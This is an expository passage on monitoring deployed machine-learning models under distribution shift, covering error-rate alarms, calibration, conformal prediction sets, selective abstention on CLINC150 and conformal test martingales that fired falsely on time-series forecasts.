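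The estimate is unbiased however bad the helper is, provided that the labelled cases are a random draw and the operator sets η before seeing the new data. A bad helper makes it noisier, though. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step and the best η, the variance is

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

times what it would be with the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between true errors and errors as judged by the helper. With one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance to 40%, but a correlation of 0.3 only to 92%. The method loses some of this gain because the estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, which requires a wider bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculate η from the previous 60 steps, so that a poor helper gets little weight.

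Tests of the method used an image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures and a small language model given harder questions from step 200 onward. Each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |
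| Questions, with GPT-4.1 as helper | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 450 |

The helper shortened the delay between the error rate crossing the limit and the alarm by 20% for images and 12% for questions, or 32% with GPT-4.1, the strongest helper tried. At one label per step, that saves 30 to 80 labels, a modest gain for thousands of extra judgements by the helper. The saving matters more when each label is a specialist's diagnosis. When the image classifier served as its own helper, with squared error as the loss, the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790.

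Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came 250 steps after the questions became harder. The default settings allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. In a separate check on the language model with no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

The telecommunications test simulated a receiver that decodes radio signals while the transmission path changes. For monitoring, each transmitted block contained one symbol that the receiver already knew, which served as a label, and 32 unlabeled data symbols. Each label used transmission capacity instead of an expert's time. The decoder also served as the helper, and alarms again came earlier on average than with labels alone, though Zhang and colleagues plot the delays without giving numbers.

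### Monitoring the error rate without new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the rule for operators who get no labels after release. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. Its predictions can be inaccurate, as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones. They use labelled reference data to choose a threshold that flags many of the large errors and few other cases. After release, they track the share of cases flagged.

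Suppose false flags made up 2% of the reference cases and the monitor now flags 16% of new cases. If false flags are no more common than before, at least 14% of the new cases have large errors. The false-alarm guarantee depends on that condition, which held in only about half of the experiments. In the others, false flags often rose by less than 1 percentage point, which would usually matter little to an operator with a 3-point tolerance.

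On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the researchers instead put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, it detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, they trained income models for one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

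They also compared the method with Detectron, the disagreement test by Ginsberg and colleagues, on health survey data. With 3,000 new cases, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 63% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The comparison may be unfair to Detectron. It raised an alarm in 88% of trials with 1,000 unshifted cases, although its limit is meant to keep that rate at 5%.

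Some models adjust themselves after release to each new batch of unlabelled inputs. This can keep them accurate for longer, but it can also severely reduce their accuracy. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free rule to such models. The method flags cases in which the model gives its chosen answer a low probability. Because adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, the method resets the threshold at every step by running the current model on 1,000 labelled reference cases.

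Their guarantee has a weaker condition, which allows false flags to become more common as long as the increase is no larger than the share of cases with errors that the monitor fails to flag. This condition held in nearly all their tests, apart from small violations in the first steps and a lasting one for a model that did not adapt and received very noisy images. In one experiment, they made a model adapt so fast that it assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

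| Method | Labels needed after release | Condition for the false-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Every case counted | Independent cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few at each step | Independent cases, with labelled ones drawn at random |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Independent cases, and false flags no more common than in the reference data |
| Schirmer and colleagues | None | Independent cases, and any rise in false flags no larger than the share of missed errors |

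Checking either of the last two conditions requires labels from the new data, and meeting them doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect harm. Like D3M, these monitors would miss the effect of a new treatment that leaves patients' records unchanged. The extra missed errors make Schirmer and colleagues' condition easier to satisfy, so the guarantee holds even though the monitor raises no alarm.

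In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, this label-free method raised no alarm during the period they studied, while one label per step was enough for the other two methods to raise one. An operator who can get even a few labels should probably use them.

### Late labels and missing labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule also keeps its guarantee when labels arrive late and in batches. But the alarm is delayed by at least the time the labels take to arrive, which is two weeks for 14-day mortality and a year for many loans.

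The operator has to avoid counting early labels before the others arrive. If a patient dies on day 2, the hospital knows the outcome that day, but it can't record a 14-day survival until day 14. A monitor that adds each outcome as it becomes known will overrepresent deaths among recent patients. If the model rarely predicts death, most of those deaths count as errors, and the error rate appears to rise. The hospital should wait until every patient in a batch has reached day 14 and then add the whole batch.

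When labels arrive only at every k-th step, Zhang and colleagues use their own estimate at those steps and Schirmer and colleagues' label-free bound in between. In an image test, combining the two raised an alarm earlier than using labels alone, but it also requires the label-free bound's condition to hold.

Selective labels are a more serious problem, because more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a model is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 cases, and is wrong on 400 of them and on 100 of the other 8,000. Its true error rate is 5%. Experts review all the doubtful cases but only a random one in 20 of the rest, so they find 400 errors in the first group and about 5 in the second, which gives an error rate of about 17% among the 2,400 labelled cases. Prediction-powered monitoring would not reliably correct this, because it assumes the labelled cases are typical of all cases.

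If the operator knows each case's chance of getting a label, they can weight each labelled case by the inverse of that chance. Each of the 5 errors then counts as 20, and the estimated error rate is (400 + 100)/10,000, the correct 5%. The large weights make the estimate noisier, so the confidence sequence needs wider bounds and the alarm comes later.

Weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of being labeled. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't tell whether its scorecard has begun to reject good customers. To find out, it would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject and accept the losses.

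## An election forecast and an intent classifier: adjusting confidence while the data change

After a distribution-shift alarm, an operator can stop using the model or keep it running and change how much to trust each output. For example, a forecaster can widen the range around each prediction, and a chatbot can decline to handle the requests it is most likely to misunderstand. These adjustments are based on the model's past errors, so they can fail when it makes different errors on new data.

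### Why stated confidence loses its calibration

Engineers often calibrate a neural network after training it. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant that best fits held-out labelled data. Suppose a network classifies 90% of clear photographs correctly, but its average confidence is 95%. Temperature scaling can bring the average down to 90%. If the photographs then become blurred and accuracy falls to 60%, the same constant might bring confidence down only to 80%, because engineers fitted it to clear photographs.

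Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this effect in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted two image collections in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and replaced random values in data on clicks on online advertisements. They then grouped each network's predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives the median gap over the shifted versions of each dataset, in percentage points, with the upper quartile in brackets.

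| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 12.7 (28.8) | 4.9 (18.0) | 3.7 (11.0) |
| ImageNet images | 10.2 (16.4) | 7.2 (12.9) | 3.2 (5.3) |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7 (13.5) | 11.3 (14.9) | 10.0 (14.1) |

Temperature scaling helped on the images, but the gap still grew as the distortions became stronger. On the advertisement data, it hurt more than it helped. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked best on the images but didn't reduce the gap on the advertisement data.

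Language models have the same problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that models trained on human preferences were overconfident under shift and that temperature scaling only partly corrected this. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a correction that worked well on familiar data but did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another. Good calibration on test data is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated in use.

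### Prediction sets from past errors

Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, which is a set or range of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. It doesn't require the model's stated confidence to be right. *The Washington Post* used a version of it on election night in 2020 to forecast vote totals in US counties, according to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021).

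Suppose analysts have a model that predicts how much a party's vote will change in each county, and 99 counties that they did not use to fit the model have already reported. The analysts calculate the size of the model's error in each of these counties and take the 90th smallest, say 10 percentage points. For the next county, they report the model's prediction plus or minus 10 points. If the counties are exchangeable, the same ranking argument as for calibrating an alarm gives a 90% probability that the new county's error is among the 90 smallest of all 100, in which case the range contains the true result.

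In general, for n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the analysts take the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A bad model gets wide ranges, but they still meet the target coverage. For a classifier, the set contains every label that fits the input about as well as correct labels fitted past inputs.

The guarantee breaks under shift, which can come from the model as well as the data. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight language models at one numerical precision and one setting for the randomness of their output. On one dataset, sets with a 90% target averaged 90.2% coverage when the past errors came from the same settings. With errors from other settings, average coverage was 63.9%, and 50.8% for the worst choice of settings. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the corresponding figures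 were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. An operator who compresses a model to save memory should therefore collect its errors again, even if the users haven't changed.

### Weighting past errors by the density ratio

Suppose two-thirds of the counties that have reported are rural, the rest are urban, and the model is less accurate for urban ones. A range of ±10 points covers 98% of rural counties and 74% of urban ones, which averages 90%. If two-thirds of the remaining counties are urban, the same range covers only 82% of them. This is covariate shift, because the mix of counties changes while the model's accuracy for each kind stays the same.

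Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for the shift by giving more weight to past errors on inputs that have become more common. If w(x) is the density ratio, the i-th past error receives the share

p(i) = w(xᵢ) / [Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)],

where the sum runs over the past cases and x is the new input. The new case has a share too, w(x) divided by the same total. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The analysts add up the shares from the smallest error upwards and stop at the error where the total reaches the target coverage.

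In an example with nine past counties and a target of 80%, six rural counties have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and three urban ones have errors of 9, 11 and 14. Without weights, the analysts take the eighth smallest error, which gives a range of ±11 points. When the urban share doubles from a third to two-thirds, the density ratio is 2 for urban counties and 0.5 for rural ones. For a new urban county, the weights add up to 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11, including the new county's own weight of 2. The rural errors account for 3/11 of this weight, or 27%, and adding the urban errors one at a time raises the share to 45%, 64% and 82%. The share passes 80% only at the last error, so the range widens to ±14 points.

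If the target were 90%, the total would never reach it and the range would be infinite. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted cases determine the result. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 6 for these nine counties.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift with known density ratios and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%.

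An operator rarely knows the true ratios, so the usual solution is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in the classifier two-sample test. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. In the noise experiment, ratios estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage. But this experiment was easy, with only five features and a shift of exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumes.

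If the classifier detects too little of the shift, the ranges stay too narrow. In the county example, if it detects only half the change in the urban share and the errors are normally distributed, coverage recovers from 82% to 87% instead of 90%. If the classifier's probabilities are too extreme, a few cases get very large weights. One of the classifiers Tibshirani and colleagues used, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite. They had to cap the probabilities at 0.99, and some of the resulting ranges were still much wider than those from the simpler classifier.

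Even perfect ratios would not help if the relation between inputs and answers changed. Weighting also cannot account for a kind of input that never occurred in the past data, because there are no errors on such inputs to weight.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a direct formula from the size of a shift to the loss of confidence. It covers any type of shift. The operator chooses weights w(i) between 0 and 1 in advance, usually giving more weight to recent cases. Let d(i) be the total variation distance between the distribution of past case i, including its label, and that of the new case. If the cases are independent, then

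lost coverage ≤ 2 Σ w(i) d(i) / [1 + Σ w(i)].

The proof relies on swapping the new case with a past one. If the two have similar distributions, the swap hardly changes the probability of any pattern of errors, so the new case is not much more likely than the past one to have an unusually large error. By construction, cases with unusually large errors make up at most a share α of the total weight. The distances limit how far the probability of a miss can rise above α.

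If every past case is at a total variation distance of 0.02 from the new one, a 90% range still covers at least 86%. When all the past cases come from a single distribution, a simpler argument halves the maximum loss from 4 points to 2. Changing only the new case's distribution can't change the probability of any event by more than the total variation distance, so coverage is at least 88%.

The formula is more useful when the data drift. Suppose the distance grows by at most ε with each step back in time, and the operator multiplies the weight by ρ at each step. The loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. If the data changed abruptly k cases ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which for ρ = 0.99 is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster but leaves fewer errors to work with. With a 90% target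 and ρ below 0.9, the new case's share of the weight exceeds 10%, so every range is infinite.

The bound can be very loose. In the county example, the distance is 1/3, so the simpler argument guarantees only 57% coverage, while the true figure is 82%. Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version that uses the distance between the distributions of errors instead of whole cases, so it ignores changes that don't affect the size of the errors. If the county errors are normal, that distance is about 0.11, and the guaranteed coverage rises to 79%.

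But estimating the distance between errors requires labels for new cases, as does estimating λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing weights than for calculating a trustworthy confidence level. Barber and colleagues likewise advise using it where the operator knows roughly how the data are likely to change.

They compared ordinary conformal prediction with two weighted versions, again with a 90% target. One version weights only the past errors, and the other also gives the most relevant cases more weight when fitting the model.

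| Data | Ordinary | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity transfers between two Australian states | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| 2020 US election | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Shuffling the electricity data to remove the drift brought the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9%, so the order of the data had caused the earlier loss.

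The election forecast used results from the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote since 2016 in the other 1,957. It gave more weight to Eastern counties whose populations in 2016 were similar to those of the counties being predicted. Coverage improved but remained at least 6 points below the target. Errors evidently could differ between parts of the country even where populations were similar, and the method had no results from the other time zones to correct for this.

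### Adjusting after every result

On a real election night, western results do arrive, and analysts can learn from each one. Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, replaces the fixed error level α with a working level that changes after every case:

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last range failed to contain the answer and 0 if it did, and γ is the step size. The next range uses the past errors as before, but with the working level in place of α.

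With a target error rate of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss changes the level by 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.009, and a hit changes it by 0.01 × 0.1 = +0.001. A miss at the start lowers the level from 0.100 to 0.091, which raises the target coverage of the next range to 90.9%. Nine hits bring the level back to 0.100, so it stays steady on average only if one case in ten is a miss. Twelve misses in a row from 0.100 would take the level below zero. The range would then include every possible answer, so the next case would have to be a hit.

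In the county example, the level would have to fall from 0.10 to about 0.05 to restore coverage from 82% to 90%. If the errors are normal and the analysts don't add new errors to their list, the method would make half of this adjustment after about 40 counties and nine-tenths after about 140. A larger step would speed up the adjustment, but the width of the ranges would fluctuate more when nothing had changed. Gibbs and Candès analysed a simplified model of shift in which the best step is proportional to the square root of the average change in the ideal level from one case to the next.

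They tested the method on Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties, using a step of 0.005. They did not have the actual order in which counties reported, so they arranged them by time zone from east to west, and at random within each zone. They tracked coverage over 300 counties at a time. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply whenever the data moved into a new time zone. With the adaptive level, it stayed near 90% and fluctuated about as much as it would if each county were covered independently with 90% probability.

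The working level can also serve as a shift estimate. If it settles at 0.05, the model's errors have grown enough that a nominal 95% range now covers about 90%. A level near zero means past errors are almost useless for predicting current ones, and an operator could choose to withdraw the model when the level falls that low.

### The long-run guarantee and its limits

Adaptive conformal inference has a guarantee that requires no assumption about the data. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

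[max(a, 1 − a) + γ] / (γT),

where a is the starting level. The proof is short. The working level can never go more than one step below 0 or above 1, because beyond those limits the next case is certain to push it back. The level is also the sum of all the past adjustments, so misses and hits must nearly balance at the intended rate.

For a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 91/T, so it takes 9,100 cases to guarantee an error rate within 1 percentage point of the target. For 3,000 counties and the step of 0.005 used in the election test, the theory guarantees only that coverage is between 84% and 96%, and the actual result was much better than that.

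*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of data. It does not give the probability that any one range is right. A method that reported an infinite range nine times and an empty one the tenth time would also have 90% coverage.

The guarantee doesn't apply within each group either. If rural and urban counties arrive in random order, the adaptive method would reach 90% coverage overall with ranges that cover 99.7% of rural counties and only 85% of urban ones. An operator can adjust the level separately for each group known in advance, but each adjustment then relies on fewer cases. For individual inputs, Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method guaranteeing 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution, must produce ranges of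 infinite expected length.

The error measure matters too. Gibbs and Candès also forecast how much share prices would fluctuate from day to day. Coverage stayed close to 90% when they divided each error by the predicted fluctuation, but swung widely when they used the raw error, even though the level was adapting.

The method also needs the true outcome of each prediction before it makes the next one. That is realistic for an election night or a daily share price, but not for hospital deaths or loan defaults. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem.

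### Abstaining on the CLINC intent data

A wide prediction set is not much use to a system that has to act. If a virtual assistant can't tell whether a customer wants to freeze an account or close it, it should ask a person. A selective predictor answers only when a reliability score is above a threshold, and otherwise asks a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well such thresholds work when the requests change.

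The operator first chooses a target precision, the share of answered requests that the model should get right. For a target of 90%, the operator lowers the threshold step by step on labelled requests, using an exact binomial test at each step to check whether the error rate among answered requests is at most 10%. The operator keeps the lowest threshold that passes before the first failure. If none passes, the model answers nothing.

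Unlike the adaptive method's guarantee, this certificate can apply to each group of requests separately, but it needs many labels. Priye and colleagues calculate that a model with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of certification at the 90% target. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 in each, or 13,407 in each if the model's true error rate is 9%, close to the limit.

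A demanding target can also leave few of a model's outputs certified. When a language model chose which software functions to call, the researchers could certify 79% of its calls at a target of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%.

The experiments on shift used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that none of the assistant's known intents fits them. These made up 6.25% of the data available for setting thresholds but 18.18% of the official test data, so there was already a shift between the two sets as supplied.

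The researchers then raised the out-of-scope share to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target. This is label shift, and an operator who knows the old and new shares can correct it exactly by resampling the labelled data until 30% of it is out of scope. After resampling, precision rose to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. The low answer rate is probably due in part to lost data, because raising the share from 6.25% to 30% while keeping every out-of-scope request means discarding about four-fifths of the labelled set.

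When the researchers estimated the ratios with a classifier instead, the model answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%, which missed the target. At those averages, about 91 of the 687 answers per 1,000 requests would be wrong, compared with about 30 of 455 with the exact correction. More than a quarter of the additional answers would be wrong. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the service answers more requests and so appears to be working better.

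In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept the inputs the same but changed some of the correct answers, so that a fraction of the model's confident, correct answers became errors. Every density ratio was then 1, so reweighting had no effect. Resetting the thresholds on newly labelled requests did help. At a severity of 5%, it gave a precision of 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run, so the model answered nothing. This is correct under the rule, but a business would still need enough people to handle all the requests.

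An operator also has to notice when new labels are needed. The researchers tried a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated testing. It detected a shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A confidence sequence might do better, but small changes take many labels to detect with any method. Labelling a small random sample all the time and resetting the thresholds on a schedule would be safer than waiting for an alarm.

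## Time-series forecasting: an alarm with a guarantee that fired in every run

An operator who learns the true outcome of each forecast can correct both the forecasts and the ranges around them. If an alarm controls these corrections without human review, a false alarm changes the forecasts. The operator therefore needs an alarm that stays reliable however long it runs, and a method called the conformal test martingale is meant to provide one.

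### A bet against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a running bet that the data are not exchangeable. For each new case, the operator calculates a score, such as the size of the model's error. The p-value is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the earlier p-values don't help predict it.

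As in error-rate monitoring, an imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1. Here the bet is on small p-values, which mean unusually large errors. One such bet multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p, where p is the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. The multiplier averages 1 over all p-values from 0 to 1, so the bet is fair as long as nothing has changed. If errors become larger, small p-values become common and the stake tends to grow.

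Ville's inequality, which the confidence sequences for error rates also rely on, therefore applies here. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so the average stake over many repetitions stays at 1. Since a stake can't be negative, the average would exceed 1 if more than 1 in 20 repetitions reached 20. So if the data are exchangeable, an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

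### WATCH and mild covariate shift

An ordinary martingale also raises alarms for harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that tolerates mild covariate shift. The paper's example is a sepsis model in a hospital that begins to treat more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict.

WATCH runs two martingales. The main one uses the model's errors, and the other uses only the inputs and grows when new cases lie unusually far from earlier ones. When the input martingale passes a set limit, WATCH starts to weight past errors by a density ratio estimated with a classifier, as in weighted conformal prediction. The p-value is then a share of the total weight instead of a share of the cases.

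In the example with nine past counties, suppose a new urban county has an error of 12 points. Only one earlier error, 14 points, is larger, so without weights the p-value is between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the tie-break. With weights that account for urban counties becoming more common, the larger error and the new case each have a weight of 2 out of 11, so the p-value is between 0.18 and 0.36. At the midpoints of these ranges, the bet above would multiply the stake by 1.29 without weights and by 0.96 with them, so the weighted bet no longer treats the error as evidence of any change beyond the increase in urban counties.

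If weighting can't account for the errors, the main martingale keeps growing and WATCH raises an alarm. If the input martingale has stayed low, the operator can infer concept shift. If both have risen, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too large to correct. This rule could mislead an operator when inputs and correct answers change together, because both martingales would rise and WATCH would report only the change in inputs.

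Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. In one test, they added a harmless covariate shift to the medical data after 500 cases. The ordinary prediction ranges then contained the true value more often than their 90% target, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the ranges, kept coverage near the target and raised no alarm. They also tested both methods on photographs that they made progressively brighter. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, while WATCH raised one only at the most severe.

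They also introduced harmful concept shifts and counted the cases until an alarm, with the lifetime false-alarm rate capped at 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas, and its tolerance for mild shifts slowed it very little compared with the ordinary martingale. But the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas check whether the model's ranges miss the answer too often, while a martingale can respond to any change in the size of the errors.

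The guarantee for WATCH also has conditions. Early versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values were independent for any data distribution. Prinster and colleagues found a gap in the proof when they reviewed the theory with Claude Opus 5, a language model, and the current version gives a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem allows a new case to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Independent cases satisfy this condition, but a series in which today's value resembles yesterday's generally doesn't.

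WATCH also stops adding cases to its comparison set once weighting begins, so later p-values all depend on the same past cases. The guarantee then strictly requires a fresh comparison set for every case, or one large enough to match the true distribution of errors. These departures are modest when cases arrive independently, as in the experiments, where the researchers drew them at random from fixed datasets.

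### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an ordinary martingale on data that arrive in order. They used three time-series foundation models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, which can forecast a new series without further training. Each model forecast the next 96 steps of five public series: two of oil temperature in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic.

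The models stayed fixed. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates its estimates with each new observation, learned a correction for each of the 96 steps. The filter also estimates how uncertain its corrections are, and new errors change them more when that uncertainty is higher.

The martingale divided each forecast's error by the filter's expected error, then ranked the result among the previous 250. When its stake reached 20, it raised an alarm and restarted from 1. Each alarm made the filter adapt faster for the next 50 steps, on the assumption that the series had changed. A separate rule shrank or ignored very large errors to protect the filter from isolated bad readings. Han and Qu fixed all the settings and criteria before running the tests.

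They ran three versions of the system on each combination of model and series, with three random seeds. All 135 runs produced at least one alarm, half of them within the first 460 steps, and some produced more than a thousand. If the scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would limit the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7.

The 135 runs reuse the same five series, so they are not 135 independent pieces of evidence. Han and Qu had added no errors to the data, but they don't claim that the series were free of real change, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Two control experiments show that the alarm could fire without drift and that the programming was not at fault. When the researchers fed random, exchangeable scores to the same alarm, at most 1 run in 60 produced an alarm. They then ran the whole system, including corrections, on artificial data with no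 drift. Each of the 60 runs produced between 33 and 42 alarms, and the first always came within 67 steps.

### Overlapping forecasts and a filter that is still learning

*The Premise Is the Problem*, an October 2026 follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues, traces the alarms to several causes. One is serial dependence, meaning that values close together in time are related. Forecasts of the next 96 hours made at noon and at 1 p.m. have 95 hours in common, so a single unusual hour enters 96 successive scores.

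Even if the errors in separate hours are independent and the forecasts are as good as possible, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbouring scores and 0.5 for scores 48 steps apart. Four p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the stake in the example above to 25. Four in a row at or below 0.05 would occur by chance once in 160,000 tries if the scores were independent, but a large error in a single hour can produce them when the forecasts overlap.

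Another cause is that the martingale's scores depend partly on the filter itself. Each score is an error divided by the filter's current estimate of the noise in the data. In the simulation without drift, that estimate started too high and gradually fell, so the average score rose from about 90 to 96 although the data had not changed. New scores therefore tended to rank above old ones, which made the martingale grow. Turning off the response to alarms made no difference, because the filter's learning was enough to trigger them.

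The researchers isolated these causes by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Data | Condition | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, no overlap | Filter learns the noise level | 60 of 60 |
| Artificial, no overlap | Noise level held fixed | 1 to 3 of 60 |
| Artificial, no filter | Separate noise for each forecast | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| Artificial, no filter | Overlapping forecasts share noise | 58 or 59 of 60 |
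| Real | Noise level held fixed | 45 of 45 |
| Real | No filter, errors of the original models | 45 of 45 |

The last two rows show that neither cause is the whole explanation. The forecasting models' own errors were serially dependent before any filter corrected them. Scoring each of the 96 forecast steps separately removes the direct overlap, but 73% of the resulting score series still triggered an alarm.

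Changing the alarm didn't solve the problem either. Han and Qu's version differed from the textbook martingale by using a sliding window and restarting after each alarm, but the textbook version also reached the alarm limit of 20 in all 180 runs. When the limit was raised to a million in 90 of those runs, the alarm still fired in all 90.

Han and colleagues also tried WATCH on the saved scores. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs, including 141 in which weighting had not yet begun. On three of the five series, the classifier separated old inputs from new ones almost perfectly, which left an effective sample size of about one past case. The researchers chose the input features and some of the settings, so a different configuration might do better. But weighting is designed to correct for changed inputs and does not remove the dependence between successive errors.

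### How repeated alarms multiplied an error

Each false alarm in this system changed the filter, whereas a false alarm that a person reviews just takes some time. Han and Qu followed the worst case, which occurred in the weather series with forecasts from TimesFM 2.5, step by step.

For most of the series, the filter's squared error was below 1. Shortly before step 18,536, it rose to between 8 and 37, and the martingale began to raise an alarm every 5 to 10 steps. Each alarm raised the filter's allowance for change to ten times its usual level. This increase was supposed to fade over 50 steps, but each new alarm reset it, so it never dropped below eightfold. Each alarm also quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its current corrections, so new errors changed them more.

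At step 18,536, the filter was already failing without the alarm, with a squared error of 9,800. The response to the alarm raised that error to 115,500, about 12 times as high. The average error over the whole series rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two forecasting models, the error grew so large that the researchers' safety limit stopped all six runs.

Later tests identified the quadrupling as the main cause of the failure, since it reproduced the failure on its own and the tenfold increase did not. Across all the series and types of corrupted data, 60 of 450 runs hit the safety limit with the full response, compared with 1 of 450 without the quadrupling.

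The worst failures also depended on the filter receiving all 96 correct answers immediately after each forecast, although in practice the last one arrives 96 steps later. When Han and Qu delayed the answers by 96 steps, none of the nine runs on the uncorrupted weather series hit the safety limit. The final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as without the alarm, which is a better guide to the harm an operator might see.

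### The part that helped

The rule for very large errors helped more than the martingale. It follows the statistician Peter Huber's idea of limiting how much any single observation can change an estimate. The filter treats errors above a fixed threshold as smaller than they are, and ignores errors above three times that threshold.

To test this rule, the researchers added large, isolated mistakes to 5% of the correct answers the filter learned from. The table shows how much forecast error increased on the three series where these mistakes seriously affected the unprotected filter. The figures come from the October rerun.

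| Series | Filter alone | Full system | Huber rule, suspended after alarms | Huber rule, no martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature, hourly | 332% | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| Oil temperature, every 15 minutes | 270% | 681% | 63% | −1% |
| Traffic | 373% | 35% | 10% | 0% |

The simplest version, with a fixed threshold and no martingale, worked best. In the other two protected versions, every alarm switched off the rule for 50 steps, so frequent alarms left the filter unprotected.

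The fixed threshold has no guarantee. It was meant to affect 0.1% of ordinary steps but affected a median of 34%. It also treats a lasting change as a string of isolated mistakes. After a large permanent shift in the series, the filter with the fixed threshold had 8.9 times the error of the unprotected filter because it kept rejecting the evidence it needed to adapt.

### Monitoring the uncorrected model

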